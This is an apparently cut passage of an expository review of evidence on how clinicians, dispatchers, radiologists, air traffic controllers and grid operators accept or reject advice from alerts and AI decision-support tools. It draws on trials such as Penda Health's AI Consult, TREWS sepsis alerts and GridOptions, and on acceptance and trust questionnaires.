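The dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because 82 per cent of the alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised, but only 2.7 per cent more ambulances overall.

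An emergency service might well accept that trade-off, since a patient in cardiac arrest needs help within minutes. If so, the service lost something when dispatchers ignored the alerts, even though they were right to doubt each one. How much it lost is uncertain because the researchers did not compare survival, and some of the 54 patients would have died anyway.

### Sepsis alerts and the problem of who responds quickly

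Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and doctors try to treat it early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to estimate from hospital records which patients are developing sepsis. Staff respond to an alert by entering their assessment in the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years at five American hospitals, where TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an assessment for 89 per cent of them, and for 73 per cent within three hours.

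These figures measure how often staff responded to alerts, not how often they agreed with them. Only 38 per cent of the assessed alerts were for confirmed sepsis. A hospital could therefore correctly report either a response rate of 89 per cent or an acceptance rate of 38 per cent for the same tool.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at these hospitals and compared those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with the rest. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group after adjustment for other differences (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This was a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent, which implies death rates of roughly 14.3 per cent in the first group and 17.6 per cent in the second.

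However, which alerts clinicians confirmed quickly was not random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a slow response may mean the care team was small or overwhelmed, and such a team's patients may do worse with or without an alert. If better staffing improved both survival and response speed, patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly would survive more often even if quick confirmation saved nobody.

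| | Patients | Die | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 600 | 12% | 480 | 120 |
| Overstretched wards | 400 | 22% | 160 | 240 |

The death rate is then 14.5 per cent among patients with quick confirmation and 18.7 per cent among the others. This 4.2-point gap is larger than the one found for TREWS, even though the alerts in the example are useless.

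Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such factors as they could, so if prompt responses had no benefit, an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to account for the whole result. If clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked most ill, the comparison would instead understate the benefit. Every patient in the study had an alert, so the study could not show how patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

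Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is thinner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial at one hospital in Thailand in which alerts did change treatment. In the alert group, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent under ordinary care. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pools 18 studies and finds a 19 per cent lower risk of death where emergency departments had alert systems. That is encouraging, but hospitals often introduce an alert together with other improvements in sepsis care, and comparing death rates before and after cannot separate the alert's effect from theirs.

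Results for one sepsis tool are also weak evidence about another. A widely used commercial model, tested on 38,455 hospital stays, detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had good reason to ignore most of them.

### How much weight radiologists give to AI

Dispatchers and sepsis teams either act on an alert or don't, which makes it hard to tell how much the advice influenced them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured that influence more precisely with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients and moved a slider to give the probability of each abnormality. For some cases, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probabilities, or both. Some radiologists assessed the same patient with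 and without the AI.

The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate still. But showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history did.

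The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Seeing its estimate narrowed the average distance between their estimate and the AI's by 18 per cent. To find out how they used it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

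Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b and d equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 30 per cent, and the AI's output is six times as likely for a patient who has the abnormality as for one who doesn't. If that evidence is independent of what the radiologist has already seen, the correct estimate is 72 per cent. With the measured weights, the radiologist would estimate only 43 per cent.

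Besides giving the AI's evidence too little weight, the radiologists mistakenly treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone cannot explain the results, because giving good evidence too little weight still moves an estimate in the right direction. If 10 per cent of patients have an abnormality, an AI estimate of 30 per cent is above average, so by itself it counts as evidence that the abnormality is present. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow and already put the chance at 50 per cent should perhaps lower that estimate after seeing the AI's. With the measured weights, this radiologist would raise it to 59 per cent.

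The results fit this account. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Forty-eight per cent of the radiologists did better on average with the AI.

These experts gave a good tool too little weight, which is disuse, but urging them to give it more could worsen their other mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it would be best to assign most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate.

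The AI was an academic model that used only the X-ray, and the radiologists had seen fifty sample cases with its output before they started. They might learn when to trust it after months of daily use. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### AI Consult and the warnings left in red

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried to get its staff to make more use of a computer's advice. Its clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which let them ask a large language model to comment on a visit. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

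Penda rebuilt the tool so that it ran automatically. When a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the notes and returned one of three colours. Green meant no concern. Yellow showed a bell that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still made the final decision.

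*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the notes was still red when last checked. In the first weeks this was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Clinicians who saw the warnings were leaving problems in place about as often as those who did not, which an ordinary log of acceptances could not have shown.

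Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. Clinicians also learned their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their colleagues, which surprised many of them.

| | Early in the rollout | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, clinicians who saw warnings | 35–40% | 20% |
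| Left in red, clinicians who did not | 35–40% | 40% |
| First check red, clinicians who saw warnings | 45% | 35% |
| First check red, clinicians who did not | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The fall in visits that started red suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before any warning appeared. Counting only accepted warnings would therefore have understated the tool's influence, because a clinician who avoids the problem doesn't trigger the warning.

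To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found errors less often in the notes of clinicians who saw the warnings, and the table gives the differences.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once coaching had begun |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
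| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and about 49 per cent with it.

The pattern makes it plausible that clinicians made fewer errors because they acted on more warnings, but Penda did not assign the coaching at random. During the first month Penda also revised the prompts, made the software respond faster and fixed warnings that had not appeared reliably. The effect on treatment errors rose from 4 to 13 per cent, but by a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, this change falls just short of statistical significance.

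The reviewers also worked from notes, without seeing patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been omissions from the record. The reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

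In some of the visits left in red, the clinician was right to reject the tool's advice. One clinician complained that it kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end, a tenth of the clinicians had a left-in-red rate of zero. Penda treated that as success, but a clinician can reach zero only by clearing every red flag, including the mistaken ones.

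Ignoring a warning may also have led to a death. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain also died after the software had produced red warnings, which nobody was meant to see.

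### The 2026 trial of AI Consult

A trial designed to measure effects on patients' health followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and tracked 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

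Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics and clinicians. After the researchers adjusted for this imbalance, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, though it makes a large one unlikely.

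Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses. The experts considered 92 per cent of the warnings wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| What the clinician did | Share of red warnings |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The acceptance rate is therefore 20 or 77 per cent, depending on whether partial agreement counts as acceptance. The experts judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Most of the apparent loss came from following the advice only in part, which would not show up in a log limited to "accept" and "reject".

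Clinicians often failed to use good advice, and the tool made little difference to patients. One reason for the small effect is that about 98 per cent of patients recovered without treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death. Another reason is that the trial, unlike the coached rollout, added no incentives to use the tool. The trial also began in the same network four days after the period covered by the earlier study, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult.

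The tool did improve the records. Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes as good when the clinician had used it. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

A trial that counts treatment failures within 14 days could easily miss some benefits. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent one child home if AI Consult had not double-checked her work. She instead referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. This single case cannot show how often such benefits occur.

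### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and required reasons

Designers can also try to raise acceptance by changing the alerts, most simply by showing fewer. After feedback from clinicians, TREWS's developers made one version wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. In the two-year evaluation, 38 per cent of assessed alerts were for confirmed sepsis, while alerts based on similar criteria in older systems had been correct less than 20 per cent of the time. But waiting delays the alert, and the tool is meant to catch sepsis early.

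AI Consult's colours are a form of tiered alert, in which only the most serious warnings interrupt the user. Penda found in testing that clinicians began to ignore warnings if the threshold for red was too low, so it stopped the software from showing red for every missing detail of a patient's history. It also fixed a fault that made acknowledging one red warning trigger another. Clinicians' "thumbs down" ratings fell from about 13 per cent in the first two weeks to 4 to 7 per cent.

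These changes were sensible, but Penda did not compare tiered with untiered warnings. The colours alone did not get clinicians to act. They were there from the start, and in that early period almost as many visits ended with a red warning when clinicians could see the warnings as when they could not.

Requiring operators to give a reason slows rejection but does not prevent it. The Boston hospitals required one, and doctors still overrode most drug allergy alerts. Only a comparison with alerts that asked for no reason could show whether the requirement reduced overrides. Doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense into the reason field, which suggests that asking for a reason does not always make people think.

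### An alert that almost blocked the order

The most forceful approach is to stop the operator from going ahead. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a "nearly hard stop" alert at two hospitals in Philadelphia. It appeared when a clinician ordered either the blood thinner warfarin or the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient already taking the other, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The clinician usually had to call the pharmacy to proceed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned to express concern.

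The main measure was whether the clinician refrained from ordering the drug again within 10 minutes. Clinicians refrained after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocking group (57.2 per cent) and in 20 of 148 cases in the control group (13.5 per cent), according to results quoted in a medical blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (doctorrw, 2010). This is a very large difference for a drug alert.

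The university's review board stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the blocking group had needed one of the drugs and received it late. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of them.

The main measure could not have revealed this problem, because an order abandoned for 10 minutes counted as a success even when the patient needed both drugs despite the risk. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response, so the block seems to have changed roughly 85 decisions. The four known delays were about one in 21 of those. Whether that was too many depends on how many cases of bleeding the other changes prevented, which cannot be determined from a count of reorders.

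In the formula for joint success, the block raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice. A softer alert lets clinicians act on information the software lacks, such as why a patient needs a particular antibiotic, whereas the block left them little choice but to comply.

### Higher acceptance and better outcomes

| What researchers introduced | Effect on operators' responses | Effect on decisions or patients |
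|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alerts | Almost no change in speed | No reliable rise in recognition |
| AI estimates for radiologists | Estimates moved towards the AI's | No average gain in accuracy |
| Sepsis alerts in Thailand | More patients treated within an hour | Earlier antibiotics |
| AI Consult with coaching and repairs | Visits left in red fell to 20%, against 40% without visible warnings | Fewer errors in the notes; no reliable change in how patients felt |
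| AI Consult without added incentives | Clinicians followed 77% of red warnings at least partly | Better notes; no reliable change in treatment failure |
| Nearly blocking drug alert | Desired responses in 57%, against 14% | Four patients treated late |

The strongest evidence for improving both decisions and acceptance is for coaching combined with software repairs. The blocking alert had the largest effect on acceptance, but it was also the only intervention with recorded delays in treatment. The Copenhagen trial and the reviews of AI Consult's warnings also support the claim that operators reject some good advice, but they do not show how much this harmed patients.

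A more direct test would give every clinician the same tool and randomly assign only the coaching. If the coached clinicians accepted more advice and their patients did better, the extra acceptance would be the likely cause. Penda came close to this design, but it coached all the clinicians who had the tool.

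## Questionnaires and interviews

Penda's software recorded that clinicians left warnings in place, but not why. To learn operators' reasons, researchers usually interview them or give them questionnaires that turn their opinions into scores. Both methods are cheap and work even for tools that haven't been built yet, but the answers describe operators' attitudes rather than their decisions.

### Acceptance scales

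The best-known questionnaire was designed for office software and is based on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a system if they expect it to be useful and easy to use, and this intention leads them to use it. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined the model with seven others in the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). UTAUT keeps usefulness and ease of use under new names, and adds pressure from other people and practical support such as training. Both models predict whether people will adopt a system rather than whether they will accept a particular recommendation.

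Researchers in transport have developed shorter scales.

| Scale | Sample item, in substance | Scoring | Developed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology acceptance model | The system would help me finish tasks more quickly | 1 to 7, averaged separately for usefulness and ease of use | Office software |
| UTAUT | People who matter to me think I should use it | 1 to 7, averaged for each factor | Software at work |
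| Van der Laan scale | Annoying or nice | −2 to 2 for nine pairs of words, averaged separately for usefulness and satisfaction | Driver assistance |
| Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) | Is it satisfactory without improvement? | Yes-or-no questions that lead to one rating from 1 to 10 | Air traffic control |
| SATI, a trust index | The system was reliable | 0 (never) to 6 (always) for six statements, averaged | Air traffic control |

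The van der Laan scale has two scores because a tool can be useful and unpleasant at once. If a controller rates a tool 2 for useful, 1 for good, 1 for effective, 2 for assisting and −1 for raising alertness, the usefulness score is 5/5, or 1. If the same controller gives −1 for pleasant, −1 for nice, 0 for likeable and 0 for desirable, the satisfaction score is −2/4, or −0.5. A single average of all nine ratings would be about 0.3, which would hide the controller's dissatisfaction.

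Only CARS and SATI come from work with the kind of operator discussed here. *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)* (Lee, Kerns and Bone, 2001) describes a scale that NASA developed while evaluating a tool for spacing aircraft on final approach. The scale is modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) describes how SATI was developed and validated. Davis tested his questions on IBM staff and business students. Validating a scale generally means checking that people answer it consistently and that it measures the intended attitude, so a validated scale may still be a poor guide to how much advice someone will accept.

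### Trust scales

Acceptance scales measure whether operators want a tool, and trust scales measure whether they believe it works as it should. A controller might trust a conflict detector but not want it because its warnings arrive too late, or might want a tool that is often wrong if its mistakes are easy to spot.

The two kinds of scale overlap in practice. One of SATI's six statements is that the system was useful, which would fit just as well in an acceptance scale. Moritz Körber's 19-item questionnaire, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes "The system works reliably" but also "I already know similar systems" and "The developers are trustworthy". A respondent could therefore score higher on some items without thinking any better of the tool.

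A widely used trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", each rated from 1 to 7. On the page *Trust in automation*, the database's expert reviewers criticize the scale, noting that its developers did not report how they turned their initial list of words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

A trust scale designed for air traffic management was particularly sensitive to changes in student controllers' trust during a 16-week course, according to The Conversation's *How much should air traffic controllers trust new flight management systems*.

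### Where controllers turn against automation

In a 2012 paper, Marek Bekier, Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson looked for the "tipping point" at which air traffic controllers are no longer willing to accept automation. Controllers answered questions about hypothetical tools. In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier reports that they turned against automation when it took the decision away from them. People who were not controllers turned against it at the same point, so professional pride is probably not the main explanation.

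A tool that only recommends does not cross that line, yet controllers in NASA's simulation rejected more than half of the solutions they had asked for. Opposition to automation in principle therefore does not explain well why operators reject recommendations.

Trust and job satisfaction, two of the usual predictors, explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation. Predicting each controller's willingness from those scores would give a typical error about 2 to 4 per cent smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

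For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers at one European organisation to find better predictors of acceptance. Radar work, including detecting and resolving conflicts, made up 15 of the 39 answers about what motivated them most. The most common complaint was having no traffic. The controllers wanted automation to take over boring and standardised tasks and leave them the core work. A tool that resolves conflicts instead does the part of the job that many controllers enjoy.

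When the controllers described the features they would insist on in a new tool, 53 per cent of their answers concerned user-friendliness, 25 per cent qualities such as accuracy, and 22 per cent suitability for the task. Bekier then tested these three factors on people who were not controllers, and the factors hardly helped to predict willingness. These might work better for controllers, but people asked for reasons may also give sensible ones that have little influence on what they want.

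All 20 controllers also said that automation could not yet do their core tasks better than a human. Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading. Controllers have a stake in the answer, since their employer might act on it.

People's opinions of a hypothetical tool may change once they use a real one. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people trained on a simulated air traffic control task and then did it once with automation and once without. After working with the automation, they were willing to accept less of it than before. Designers cannot assume that familiarity will make operators more accepting, although one short exercise may not show how they would respond after months of use.

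### Why doctors want reminders, or don't

Clinical software often consists of separate rules, so doctors can say more precisely which advice they want. *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?* (Medlock, Eslami and colleagues, 2017) surveyed Dutch general practitioners about 20 rules for treating elderly patients. One rule was to check potassium and kidney function within two weeks after a patient starts a certain type of blood pressure drug. Of the 43 doctors who were due to receive reminders based on the rules, 28 responded, and 20 completed the survey for every rule.

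More than half of the respondents would have turned on support for 17 of the 20 rules. They could give several reasons for each choice.

| Reasons for wanting support | Share | Reasons for declining it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am responsible for this action | 73% | I can easily recognise when it is needed | 60% |
| I might forget | 60% | I will not forget | 31% |
| Failing to act could harm the patient | 41% | It would interrupt my way of working | 30% |
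| I often don't realise that a patient needs this | 34% | It could be useful for others, but not for me | 28% |

Doctors cited frequently wrong advice in only 7 per cent of refusals. They mostly declined support because they were confident in their own ability, which fits the theory that people weigh trust in a tool against trust in themselves. That confidence may be misplaced, because people rarely know what they have forgotten.

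The doctors tended to want help with rules they thought they followed fairly often but not always, and to decline it for rules they thought they almost always or seldom followed. A reminder could change the most decisions where doctors seldom follow a rule, but some of them may not follow it because they disagree with it. Doctors were much more likely to want help with a rule if they thought it should be followed.

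Although they worried about being interrupted, they also chose interruptive reminders, such as pop-up windows, more often than unobtrusive ones (54 against 35 per cent). But they had not yet received any of the reminders when they chose, and hospital doctors who receive pop-ups every day dismiss most of them.

Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 225 adult primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, an American health organisation. The doctors had been using alerts for years, and 110 replied. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they gave 3.5 to the statement that the support was worth the time it took, but 61 per cent would have reduced the number of alerts.

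Time pressure was a common reason for rejection. Eighty per cent of the doctors said they were less likely to accept alerts when behind schedule, and 84 per cent were 20 minutes or more behind at least some of the time. The controllers at Shannon, however, accepted more advice in busy traffic. This may be because a controller who accepts a turn has dealt with the conflict, whereas a doctor who accepts a vaccination reminder has added a task to a visit that is already running late.

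Sittig and colleagues found no difference in reported acceptance between doctors who were often very late and those who were not. In their discussion, they mention a strong correlation between running late and several practices, including accepting safety alerts, but do not say whether it was positive or negative. The claim that lateness reduces acceptance is therefore based mainly on doctors' descriptions of themselves.

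The survey was more useful for finding faults. Doctors wanted to turn off warnings based on out-of-date medication lists, and alerts that appeared when the patient was not there. Partly in response, the organisation switched off all its health maintenance reminders for several weeks and revised them.

### GridOptions: several options instead of one

Designers can also change what the operator has to decide. GridOptions helps operators deal with congestion at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's. Congestion occurs when lines or transformers would have to carry more power than they safely can. Operators can often relieve it by switching connections at substations, which redirects the flow.

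The tool searches for a varied set of good solutions for the next 24 hours and shows evidence for and against each one. Suppose one option would bring an overloaded line down to 99 per cent of its limit with one switching action, and another would bring it down to 90 per cent with four. An operator who trusts the weather forecast might choose the first option, while one who expects more wind than forecast might prefer the second. If the tool had shown only the four-action option, the operator who trusts the forecast would probably have rejected it, and the log would have recorded a rejection even though that operator agreed with the computer about almost everything.

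Operators first look at what will happen if they do nothing, find the congested hours and check which parts of the grid are overloaded. They then add the tool's strategies to the table, compare them and open a drawing of the exact switching actions. Because they study the problem before seeing any solutions, they are better able to judge the advice than someone who starts with a finished answer.

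All this takes time, as it did for controllers who searched CORA's lists. Grid operators have time for it when planning for the next day, but not when a line has just failed. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) observed operators at TenneT and concluded that the design should depend on the time available. For emergencies, they propose that the operator set limits, such as the region to consider, and the computer quickly search for a single plan to carry out. For day-ahead planning, they propose families of plans for different forecasts.

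Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, evaluated GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Three returned to do longer tasks and rate workload and usability.

| Measure | What it covers | Score out of 100 | Operators |
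|---|---|---|---|
| Design accuracy | Whether operators took the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency | How similar the operators' steps were to one another | 99.3 | 3 |
| Performance | Success in the small tasks, with or without help | 90 | 8 |
| Workload | Mental demand, time pressure, effort and so on; lower is better | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | Agreement with ten statements, such as that the tool is easy to use | 91.7 | 3 |
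| Trust | Confidence in AI tools and willingness to use them daily | 69.2 | 8 |

The high scores mainly show that operators could use the tool. "Performance" means finding the right screens and buttons, not relieving congestion well. Four operators completed every task without help, and nobody failed one. The usability and workload scores come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did so well in the first session. A workload score of zero is unlikely to reflect real control-room work and suggests that the trial tasks were very easy.

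Trust was moderate even among operators who used the tool almost perfectly. This may be because the questionnaire covered AI tools in general, and the operators had little experience of them.

The design is supposed to reduce both disuse and misuse, but the evaluation did not test whether it does. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks included a poor recommendation. They also did not count how often operators used the tool's strategies in their daily work. If a faulty forecast affected every option, comparing the options would not reveal the error.

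The operators may also have been generous in their answers. Viebahn works for TenneT, as did the operators he studied, and they tried the tool one at a time in their own control room. It is hard to stay anonymous in a group of eight. Medlock and colleagues did not record the interviews with doctors that they used to prepare their survey, because their advisers feared that recording would lead doctors to give socially acceptable answers.

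### One operator in a replica control room

Researchers can guard against polite answers by comparing what operators say with other measurements. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) combines a trust questionnaire with heart monitoring, computer logs and interviews. The team worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory with a replica of a grid control room, and tried the method on one experienced participant.

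The participant had to prepare a simulated grid for the loss of a line or transformer in seven scenarios. He solved each one with and without ACAT, an early prototype that used a neural network to recommend actions. After each trial he rated statements from 1 to 5. The statement that ACAT analysed problems consistently, for example, had a counterpart about the written operating procedures, which he rated after trials without ACAT. A rating of 2 for ACAT is easier to interpret if the same person gives the existing method a 3.

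In five of the seven scenarios, trust in ACAT was lower than trust in the procedures on every part of the questionnaire. Trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. The participant said he needed more time to interpret ACAT's advice than to solve the problem himself. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, whereas operators know them by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers' electricity, a last resort for operators. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off any customers.

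His low trust in ACAT seems fairly reasonable for this prototype, even if it made him overlook some good advice. The researchers scored each solution for how much it disturbed the grid, with lower scores being better, and in four of the seven scenarios his score was worse with ACAT. In one scenario the score fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, but he had seen the problem before, and a repeat without ACAT also lowered the score, to 285. Another scenario is better evidence that ACAT helped, because he did it with ACAT first. He scored 491 with ACAT and 568 without, although he took 630 seconds with it instead of 417.

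His ratings of himself were less reliable. He gave his performance the highest mark in every scenario, but according to the logs, at least one of his solutions in three of them left part of the grid outside its limits. In one of the three, he had found a complete solution on the practice console but left out a step on the main console because he was confident it was unnecessary. His heart measurements also suggested a higher workload with ACAT in several scenarios, while his workload ratings hardly changed.

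We can't infer much about grid operators in general from one participant, but the results do show what a questionnaire alone would have missed.

### Swissgrid's unused adviser

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has published an account of the Optimizer, a tool that its operators hardly used. The tool recommended when to activate control energy (the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) and which offers to buy. The company says operators found it time-consuming and were sceptical, asking why a machine should suddenly do better than people with decades of experience.

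Swissgrid held open discussions with the operators, then brought interns into the control centre to help. Use of the tool rose. The company attributes the rise to earning the operators' trust, but it may have happened because the interns did the extra work that had put operators off. Managers had also made it a goal to raise the usage rate as high as possible, so the rate is weak evidence of what operators think of the advice.

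Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the Optimizer into an autopilot that activates control energy by itself, while operators check the results. This is more automation than Bekier's controllers were willing to accept, and it leaves operators with no recommendations to accept or reject. Swissgrid gives no usage rates and does not report whether the advice that operators had ignored was good. It is also describing its own success, so it has little reason to include operators who remain unconvinced.

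### Do attitudes predict decisions?

Davis found that ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and at 0.85 with how much another group expected to use one. These correlations are high, but the same people rated usefulness and reported their own use or expected use, so a wish to be consistent may have inflated them. Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed research on the technology acceptance model in 2010 and found that ratings of usefulness and ease of use were less reliably related to actual use than stated intentions were.

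Laboratory experiments have often found that people use automation more when they trust it more. Studies of professionals give a more mixed picture.

| Who took part | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Five controllers in NASA's simulation | Confidence in the computed solutions averaged 5.5 out of 7 | Accepted 46% of the solutions they requested |
| Five experienced Swedish controllers | Two had accepted advice they disagreed with | Accepted 19 of 20 advisories |
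| Doctors surveyed by Sittig and colleagues | Accepted alerts between "some" and "most of the time" | Did not explicitly follow most of the organisation's suggestions |
| The operator studied by Wenskovitch and colleagues | Trust in ACAT was about 2 out of 5 | Avoided using it in many scenarios |

Attitude and behaviour clearly agree only in the last row. But the table cannot show whether individuals' attitudes and behaviour are linked, because a group can have high average trust and low acceptance even if its most trusting members accept the most advice. To test the link, researchers need both measurements for each person. Sittig and colleagues could not match answers to individual doctors' alerts because the survey was anonymous. Anonymity encourages honest answers, but it prevents this comparison unless someone outside the organisation holds a key to the names.

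Small groups of experts are another obstacle. With eight operators, a correlation between trust and acceptance would have to reach about 0.7 before researchers could distinguish it from chance. To have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, roughly the strength implied by Bekier's lower figure, they would need nearly 200 people, which is more than most control rooms have.

Even a perfect measure of operators' trust in a tool should not predict every decision to accept or reject its advice. If it did, operators would be deciding based on their opinion of the tool without considering the advice itself.
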